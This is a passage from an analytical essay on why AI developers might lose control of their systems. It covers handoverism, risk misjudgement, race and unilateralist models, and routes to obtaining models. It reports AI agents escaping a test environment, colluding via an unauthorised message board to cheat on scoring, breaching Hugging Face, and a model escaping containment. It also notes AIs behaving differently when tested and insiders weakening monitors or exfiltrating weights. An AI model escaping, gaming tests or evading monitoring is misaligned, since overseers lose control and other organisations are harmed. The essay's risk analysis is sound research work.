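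Critics call a more hopeful version of the idea "handoverism", the view that humanity should entrust its future to a benevolent AI. Teslo says that hardly anyone she meets in San Francisco welcomes human extinction, but that handoverism is alarmingly common there, even among people who work on AI safety. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the venture capitalist Bill Gurley brought the word to a much larger audience on 16 November, days before Anthropic sold its shares to the public.

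On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus. They think that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also quoted an old Anthropic slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". She cited the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

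The rival executives in her story didn't name Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often called for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

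Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. He accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, but Axios stood by its story. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" for commercial and political positioning while building much the same products as everyone else.

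Five days later Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would be "evolving", and companies would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. Downes (2026) considered this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

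It is difficult to say who was right about Anthropic, partly because Amodei described his own opinion, while Mills's main claim was about some of Amodei's employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements. He also thinks that "top AI executives" in the Axios story mostly meant Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit.

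Nobody seems to have good numbers on how many people support handover. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community does. She had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote her essay, so the figure is better treated as an impression than a measurement. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, denies that the silent consensus exists as Ball describes it.

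### Trusting an AI is different from not caring

People who want to hand decisions to an AI they trust still care whether anyone can control it. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, but only after people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Someone with this plan has a stronger reason than most to want alignment to work, since so much would depend on it. Their L is large and positive until the handover.

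Teslo objects that she can't see how anyone could ever establish that an AI was benevolent enough. If the tests are poor, a careful handoverist gives power to an AI with unknown aims, just as a careless one does.

Amodei distinguishes governing from completing a task, but it may matter more whether people can take back the authority they give an AI. A hospital that lets an AI choose treatments can later stop doing so, and so can a city that lets one run its buses. As long as they can, they still have control in the sense that matters here, however many decisions the AI makes. A government that gave an AI command of its army, with no way to overrule it, would lose that control immediately, even if the AI did nothing wrong.

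Mowshowitz doubts that any of the companies has a real alternative to handover. He thinks handover is a bad plan, but every other plan he knows of for a world with superintelligence seems to him either worse or too unstable to last, so he would prefer not to build superintelligence. If he is right, a company could sincerely reject handoverism and still end up handing over control.

### Skill, money and access

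The Wall Street Journal essay described acceptance of human replacement as a niche position with influential believers. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told its author that only a small number of AI researchers think people should get out of AI's way, but that they hold positions "of great influence". He named none of them in the passages Landymore quotes.

The people who have spoken publicly have assets that Aum could never obtain. *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, Faggella's interview with Sutton, describes Sutton as a research scientist at Keen Technologies, a company that works on artificial general intelligence. Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the votes at Google's parent company between them. About 100 people attended Faggella's gathering in a San Francisco mansion in June 2025. Tangermann's *Perchance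 to Dream* quotes Faggella's boast that they included founders of AI companies valued at between $100 million and $5 billion.

Attending one of these events is weak evidence that someone agrees with the ideas promoted there. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a later symposium in the same series where Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him a brave man for coming.

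Someone who works at a leading lab would not need to build a dangerous AI, because their employer is already building one. They might copy the model to a computer outside the company, or weaken the system that monitors the model. A violent group would have to steal access to the model, and a lone extremist would probably have to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability.

But almost everyone around such a person wants AI to be controllable. Customers want software that does what they ask, investors want a company that can sell it, and most colleagues don't want an AI that might kill them. An engineer who wanted to free a model would have to hide the attempt from all of them, and there appears to be no public case of anyone at a major lab trying. Schmidhuber himself relies on this commercial pressure. He told his audience in 2024 that companies can sell only what customers think is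 good for them, which creates "a tremendous bias in humankind towards good AI".

Those restraints are weaker for a founder who holds a majority of the votes and can overrule investors and replace colleagues. They also do little about an employee who never breaks a rule. Someone who would welcome AI escaping human control can argue that a safeguard is too expensive or that the risk is exaggerated, and will sound just like a colleague who sincerely believes it.

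## Why would a developer that wants control fail to secure it?

Most people who call a safeguard too expensive or a risk exaggerated mean what they say. Unlike believers in AI succession, they don't want their AI to escape, but they may lose control of it anyway. Some of these reckless developers underestimate the risk. Others know about it and go ahead, usually because they fear losing to a rival more.

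### Misjudging the risk

A developer may underestimate a hundredfold how much a measure lowers the risk of losing control (q in the adoption condition). In the earlier example, where L was 1,000, such a developer valued the measure at 1 unit and refused to give up 5 units for it. It would still give up 0.5 units, so reducing that sacrifice tenfold could get the measure adopted without changing the developer's mind about the risk. A lower alignment tax can address this exception to the self-interest argument more easily than any of the others.

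Misjudgements this large are likely, because experts disagree widely about the risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Individual estimates vary much more. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has put the risk of AI wiping out humanity below 0.01%, while Roman Yampolskiy puts it above 99%.

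Suppose a measure would halve the risk, however large the risk is. With L at 1,000, a developer who puts the risk at 10% values the measure at 50 units, and one who puts it at 0.01% values it at 0.05. If the measure costs 5 units, the first developer will adopt it and the second won't, though both want to live. The survey doesn't show which of them is right, since researchers who are good at building AI may be bad at forecasting its effects.

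Some developers think the risk of losing control of their AI is very low. Rendall and colleagues mention a 2020 study that found 72 projects working on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. People who dismissed safety concerns ran several of these projects.

Real safety measures can also require substantial resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Even if monitoring prevented all wasted work, a developer concerned only with that waste would monitor its models only if it expected them to waste more than a sixth of their work otherwise. A developer that took catastrophe seriously would monitor them at a much lower expected rate of waste.

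### The unilateralist's curse

Even if developers' estimates are right on average, the most optimistic developer may decide for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem in groups where any member can take a step that affects all of them. In the 1850s, many Australians could have released rabbits into the wild. Thomas Austin, a landowner, did so in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

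The mathematics resembles that of an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the prize was worth. Suppose that deploying a certain AI would be worth −1 to the world, so nobody should do it. Each developer makes its own estimate, with a random error that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and deploys the AI if the estimate is positive. A developer therefore goes wrong if its error is greater than 1. The probability of this is

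p = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 0.16

where Φ(1) is the share of the distribution that lies below 1. If the errors are independent, all N developers hold back with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that at least one deploys is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With five developers P is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. Nobody in this example is selfish or biased towards optimism.

The result depends heavily on the developers' errors being independent. Real developers read the same research, run similar tests and hire each other's staff, so they will often make the same mistake. If they all made the same error, the chance of a wrong deployment would stay at 16% however many developers there were. The table also includes a case in between, where the correlation between any two developers' errors is 0.5. The last two columns show what happens if the developers share their estimates and all act on the average.

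| Developers | Acting alone, independent errors | Acting alone, correlated errors | Acting on the average, independent errors | Acting on the average, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | Under 0.1% | 9% |

Sharing information helps a great deal when developers know different things, but much less when they have the same blind spot. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that people often still disagree after a full discussion, and companies have commercial reasons not to hold one.

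A developer that can't talk to the others can still allow for the curse by acting only on a clearly favourable estimate. In one version of the model, the best policy for four developers is for each to deploy only if its own estimate is above 1. This cuts the chance that any of them deploys the harmful AI from 50% to about 9%, though it also stops them from deploying some AIs that would have done good.

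Companies have the opposite incentive. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone cares only about the common good, but a company also expects to make money. If the expected profit leads each developer to deploy whenever its estimate is above −0.5, the chance that at least one of five deploys rises from 58% to 84%.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* attacks the argument by building on the original paper's concession that much of what we now call progress came from people who defied prevailing opinion. The original paper's examples include Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been so deferential that a little rashness did them good. The objection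 is persuasive for whistleblowing and most inventions, because society can usually recover from a bad leak or invention. It is much weaker for an AI that might kill everyone, since no historical record could include such a failure.

The curse can also prevent developers from stopping together. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies, though they might find it hard to agree. If a worthwhile pause needed the consent of ten developers, and each had an independent 16% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the pause would fail 82% of the time.

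### Racing with open eyes

Some developers believe the risk is high and build the technology anyway. Dario Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI, while his company, Anthropic, was building some of the most capable models in the world. A person in his position can argue that stopping would only give the lead to somebody less careful.

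*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

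A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how able any team is, including their own, and that all teams choose the same s. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se, because the AI works with probability s and the team then avoids a loss of e. The cut therefore brings a benefit of εse/μ. It costs ε/n, because the team might have won anyway and its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster. Teams keep cutting until the benefit and the cost are equal, which happens at

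s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With μ set to 1, the formula gives:

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

In the race between two bitter enemies, both teams know that there is a 50% chance of disaster. Each team has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner's AI works half the time, so each has an expected payoff of 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would get 0.5. But a team that switched to complete safety alone would win only one race in eight, which would reduce its expected payoff to 0.125, so neither team switches.

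More information can make this race more dangerous. If both enemies know exactly how capable the other is, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. The leading team reduces its safety just enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by reducing its own further, and when the lead is small, that requires a large reduction. So developers may make everyone safer by sharing what they know about the dangers of an AI, but not by revealing how close they are to building one.

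Risk in this model falls too when precautions slow teams down less. Halving the slowdown for each team would cut the risk from 50% to zero in a race between two bitter enemies, and from 80% to 60% with five teams. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend reducing enmity, for example through joint projects, and encouraging teams to merge.

One exaggeration in the model is that the winner takes everything. A company that comes second in AI can still make a fortune, so enmity between companies may be well below 1. It could be higher between governments. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, at least judging by what it says and does in public. They worry that Americans who keep talking about a race could start one.

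### Leaders who are losing

Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could exceed 1, meaning that a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory, but they leave that case out of their calculations. Such a preference isn't absurd, given how officials may weigh these risks. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

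A leader who faces defeat can have sound selfish reasons to deploy an AI he may fail to control. Suppose an AI would be worth 1,000 units to a dictator if it obeyed him and 0 if it escaped. While he is secure, his position without the AI is worth 900, so he deploys it only if he has at least a 90% chance of controlling it. Once enemy troops are approaching his capital, his position without it is worth perhaps 50, so a 5% chance is enough.

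The desperate dictator still wants control. A measure that raised his chance of keeping it by ten percentage points would be worth 100 units to him, as before. But if the measure takes a year to install and he expects to be in prison within a month, he would lose everything he hoped to win by waiting for it. He would therefore refuse even a cheap safety measure if it was slow, though he would accept a quick one.

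Other leaders have wanted destruction even when it could not save them. On 19 March 1945, with the war lost, Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own industry, transport, communications and supplies. According to Albert Speer, his armaments minister, Hitler said that the Germans had proved the weaker people and that there was no reason to preserve what they would need to survive. Speer's account may be self-serving, since he later had good reason to make himself look better than Hitler, but the order is genuine.

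Speer and many local officials obstructed Hitler's demolition order, and much of what he wanted destroyed survived. An obedient AI in charge of the demolitions would have carried them out. Hitler, like an omnicidal planner, would therefore have needed a controllable AI, even though he no longer cared what happened to his country. Most leaders would not necessarily behave like him. Japan's government surrendered in August 1945, and many other defeated rulers have negotiated or fled.

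The owner of a doomsday machine benefits from being unable to stop it. The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described such a machine in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. A computer would set off enough bombs to kill everyone if an enemy did something the owner had forbidden. A threat to kill everyone, including yourself, is hard to believe because you would have no reason to carry it out. The machine makes the threat believable by taking the decision away from its owner. An off switch would undo this, since an attacker could bet that the owner would use it, so the off switch has a negative u in the adoption condition.

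Even the owner of a doomsday machine would want it to do what they intended and go off only in the circumstances it was meant to deter. In AI terms, they would want alignment but not the ability to correct the AI afterwards. A failing regime might threaten to release a dangerous AI if anyone invaded, but it would have to convince its enemies that the AI was unstoppable and would not escape in peacetime. Few failing regimes are likely to have engineers good enough to make that credible. Kahn thought a doomsday machine was unacceptable because nobody could control it.

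The nearest real example is the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching nuclear missiles if an attack killed the country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues consider it a precedent for automated launch decisions, which they think might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. But by most accounts, the Soviet system left the final decision to officers in a bunker. The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, so it could not deter anyone who didn't know about it.

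### What happened at OpenAI in 2026

There is far more evidence that AI developers misjudge risks than that they despair. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, graded eight companies' safety practices in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or D−. No company got better than a D for its preparations to prevent a catastrophe from AI more capable than humans. The grades are a year old and reflect the views of an organisation with strong opinions. But we would expect low marks for everyone if developers either undervalued safety or could not do much safety work while competing.

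In July 2026 OpenAI, one of the two highest-graded companies, lost control of some of its AI agents while testing their hacking skills. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises an investigation by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat without being caught. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that they also compromised OpenAI's own research systems.

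OpenAI didn't know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until about a week later. When Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe. A few days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI did not want to attack another company, and it already monitored its models. But it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't covered every run in which models could use tools. In the adoption condition, it seems to have set q too low for the kind of measure it needed. The models under test also had weaker safeguards than the models OpenAI sells to the public. The loss of control was temporary, since OpenAI could still stop the agents once it knew what they were doing.

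OpenAI had already found that its tests could miss dangerous behaviour. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it publicly took responsibility for the break-in, describes a model designed to work on problems for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

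OpenAI did much more after the break-in. It immediately paused some uses of its most advanced models in its research systems. In August it announced that it had stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It extended monitoring to all training and testing that involved tools, for every model above a certain level of ability. If the monitoring system flagged a serious violation, staff had to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI said the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

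Despite these measures, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September, and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then paused training for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It had also disclosed that agents had accessed government websites without permission.

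Eight days after the escape, OpenAI delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar", because it had become more persistent and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run of this kind. It described full safety cases, the detailed risk arguments that other dangerous industries use, as a goal. In November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how it combines alignment, isolated test environments, monitoring and safeguards that block harmful behaviour, from training through to release.

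So OpenAI repeatedly adopted safety measures that it had not thought necessary a few months earlier, despite competition from several other companies. This is good evidence for the self-interest argument, because the failures raised the company's estimate of the risk and it then accepted burdens it had previously avoided. Bad publicity and government pressure probably helped too, and a company that nobody was watching might have done less.

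OpenAI's rival Anthropic said in August that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right, but it too had reported agents escaping from test environments to cheat. METR mentioned those cases in July and had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

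### Can developers learn before it is too late?

Optimists can point out that other industries became safer in much the same way. Aircraft crashed, investigators worked out why, and manufacturers changed their designs. If AI developers also have many small failures before they build anything capable of a catastrophe, even those that start with a very low q will have time to correct it.

Learning from failures works only if the failures stay small. Suppose a developer needs ten failures to learn how to keep its AI under control, and each has a 1% chance of being unrecoverable. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If each failure has a 10% chance of being unrecoverable, that falls to about 35%. The real chance that a failure is unrecoverable is unknown, but it should rise as AI becomes more capable, so a developer is safer if it learns most of its lessons early.

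The risk also depends on whether developers learn from each other's failures. If five developers each go through ten failures of their own, with a 1% chance of ruin each time, the chance that everyone survives falls to about 61%. If they could all learn from the same ten failures, it would stay at 90%. METR has urged companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers conducting or reviewing the investigations. OpenAI let outsiders read about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' activity, which METR called an excellent precedent.

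A more serious difficulty is that small failures may not resemble the large one. An aircraft can't hide a cracked wing from an inspector, but some AI systems can often tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. An AI that wanted to escape might wait for a good opportunity and cause no small incidents beforehand. Its developer would then see a long record of safe behaviour and lower its estimate of the risk when it should be raising it. Rendall and colleagues fear a similar complacency, and compare it to governments assuming that deterrence will always work because decades have passed without a nuclear war.

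OpenAI took about a week to notice that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, even though the agents were impatient and conspicuous, sending about 70,000 messages.

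## Could any of these actors get an AI powerful enough to matter?

OpenAI could lose control of more than a thousand capable agents because it had trained the models behind them and had the computers to run them. A cult or a lone extremist starts without a powerful model or the computers to run one. They could train a model, download one, rent access to one, steal one, or take a job at a company that has one. These options cost anywhere from almost nothing to about a billion dollars. Most people who might want to cause a catastrophe could realistically only download a model or rent access to one.

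### Training a model

Companies rarely publish what their training runs cost, so outsiders have to estimate. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that chips and electricity for GPT-4 cost about $40 million, and that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that growth has continued, a leading run at the end of 2026 costs a little over $1 billion, not counting salaries and failed experiments.

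Aum Shinrikyo reportedly had about $1 billion in assets in 1995, worth roughly $2 billion today. On paper, that would have paid for one training run, but some of the wealth consisted of members' homes. A leading run also requires tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few companies supply, as much electricity as a town uses, and engineers who have done it before. Aum couldn't even advertise for a bacteriologist, so it would have struggled to hire those engineers.

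A weaker model costs much less to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 cost about $5.6 million, less than Aum spent on its 1990 election campaign. That figure excludes the cost of earlier research, and DeepSeek already had an excellent team. But a group today wouldn't need to train a model like V3, because it could download a much better one for free.

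Large companies and rich governments can therefore train a leading model, but none of the violent groups discussed so far can. The actors who could train one and might not secure control of it include reckless developers, a founder who believes in AI succession, and perhaps a dictator with a large national AI programme.

### Downloading a model

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has been free to download since 4 November 2026. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, holds 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 20 of them. Three standard eight-chip servers would hold the weights and leave some memory for running the model. If each chip costs $3 an hour to rent, a typical price in 2025, the three servers cost $72 an hour,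 or about $630,000 a year.

That is affordable for an organised group and for many individuals if they need the model for only a few days. It is a bigger problem for someone who wants to set an AI loose, because an escaped copy would have to keep earning or stealing that much computing power. Smaller models need far less. Models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of leading models within a year, according to a 2025 estimate in *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI.

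Most users don't need their own hardware, because hosting companies run open-weight models and charge by the token, the fragment of text that a model reads or writes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared prices while testing how well models could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that an attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with two closed models from Anthropic, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the least capable of these models, and nobody was defending the simulated networks.

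### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models are usually a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) counts how many days before an open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as high on an index of general ability. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The gap then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

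Other estimates differ because they test different abilities. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag further on those with private questions. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
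| Raschka | General ability, Amazon Ergo, the leading US open-weight model | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

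It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking for models released between January and September 2025, so on its tests open-weight models have caught up somewhat. But Epoch AI put the lag in general ability at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. All these estimates compare only publicly available models. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the best-equipped defenders are further ahead than the table suggests.

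### Does the lag protect anyone?

A small group that relies on open weights gets a model about as good as the best one was several months earlier, and others already have a better one by then. In computer security, this lag helps defenders. A software company can use a leading closed model to find and fix a flaw in its product before an open-weight model is good enough to find it. AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for this reason.

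But a security fix protects users only once they receive it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in its code but had not yet sent them to users. An attacker who can read a fix doesn't need a model capable enough to find the flaw, so having better AI helped the defenders less than one would expect.

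The most important objection to relying on the lag is that some harms need only a fixed level of ability. Write A(t) for the ability of the best closed model at time t, and ℓ for the lag. The best open-weight model then has ability A(t − ℓ). In a contest against defenders who use the best closed model, an attacker with open weights is behind by

A(t) − A(t − ℓ)

and stays behind for as long as the lag lasts. But if a particular attack needs ability K, and defenders' progress does nothing to raise K, the attacker has to wait only until A(t − ℓ) reaches K. Suppose that a closed model first becomes able to guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen in January. With a four-month lag, an open-weight model can do the same in May, and it doesn't matter that closed models have become better still.

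Four months are useful if a government has vaccines or air filters ready to deploy. If it needs three years to build them, it will be almost as unprepared at the end of the four months as at the start. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, is pessimistic about defence because a disease spreads by itself, while defending against it requires people to detect it and then organise vaccination for huge numbers of others.

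The lag should therefore be a bigger obstacle to releasing a rogue AI than to planning a biological attack. A released AI would have to survive against companies and governments with stronger AIs, so its relative ability matters, while a pathogen is just as infectious when someone else has a better model. This comparison assumes that the defenders' stronger AIs are under control.

### Can developers make open weights safe to release?

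Many developers use refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. This is weak protection once the weights are public, because people can then remove it, often easily. The developer can't recall the copies, monitor how people use them or fix a safeguard that fails.

Some recent models do little to prevent misuse even with their safeguards intact. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 would help an agent develop software attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, it helped both develop and carry out attacks, according to The Decoder. It was still well behind the leading American models at the hardest tasks.

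A developer can instead try to stop the model from learning dangerous skills. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes how the company noticed the model getting steadily better at attacking software during training, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

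Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, a short hint and three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained on all the data succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81%. Kimi K3, the previous model, scored 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

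Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the 57 points the new model would otherwise have gained on its predecessor. Hacking is largely programming, so a company can't remove much of a model's hacking ability without making it worse at the work customers want. Removing data may work better for biology, since a model can be an excellent programmer without knowing anything about viruses. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), trained small models without text on dangerous biology and found that it was hard for outsiders to put the knowledge back. The models could still use such information if somebody included it with the question.

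Moonshot also argues that the released model adds little danger because stronger closed models have been publicly available for at least three months. This reasoning works for contests between attackers and defenders, but not for harms that need only a fixed level of ability. It also doesn't account for the difference in safeguards between a closed model and one that anyone can alter.

Open weights help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos is probably right about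 hospitals, but a ban on open weights would leave them with fewer tools to protect their old computers.

### Renting access to a closed model

An extremist can subscribe to a better model than any they could download, for very little money. But the company running the model can monitor what they do with it. It can also screen its users, ban suspicious ones and run classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous answers. Amodei writes that classifiers against biological weapons make up nearly 5% of the total cost of running some of Anthropic's models.

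He worries that other companies will drop them to save money. A company that cared only about controlling its own AI would have no reason of its own to keep them, though customers, lawsuits and governments can give it one.

Renting would also have been risky for a group as secretive as Aum. Each question to a rented model leaves a record on somebody else's computer, and prosecutors in the Palm Springs case relied on such records. An actor who fears the police may prefer a weaker model on a private machine. Someone who wants to set an AI loose has another reason not to rent, because the owner can switch the model off, as OpenAI could have done with ChaosGPT.

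Criminals get around screening by buying access from illegal resellers, who hold accounts with AI companies and sell the use of those accounts. This makes it harder for a company to know who is asking, though its classifiers still run on the questions.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copied the weights of a leading closed model would have its full abilities, with nobody monitoring its use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, identifies 38 kinds of attack for stealing them, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws. It also ranks attackers by resources. Criminal syndicates, with about ten skilled people and up to $1 million, are in the middle. The most capable states, which might spend up to $1 billion on one operation, are at the top, and the researchers thought developers would need years, and government help, to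 withstand them.

Large model files take longer to steal, which helps defenders. A model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about six hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second, but 280 days if the company's network let out only 10 gigabytes a day without further approval. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in 2025 for this reason.

The best-known leaks required less skill than this. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody put them on a file-sharing network within about a week. In 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a version of an older model that the French company had shared with that customer. Companies guard their best models much more carefully, but both leaks came from people who already had access.

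An apocalyptic group with Aum's money could fund a criminal syndicate, so it could conceivably steal a model. A lone nihilist might do just as well by waiting a few months for the next openly released model.

### Acting from inside a developer

An insider needs almost no money, but has to get hired, get access to the weights or the systems that control them, and avoid being noticed. A company can reduce the danger by requiring two people to approve sensitive actions and by keeping a log that the person under suspicion can't edit.

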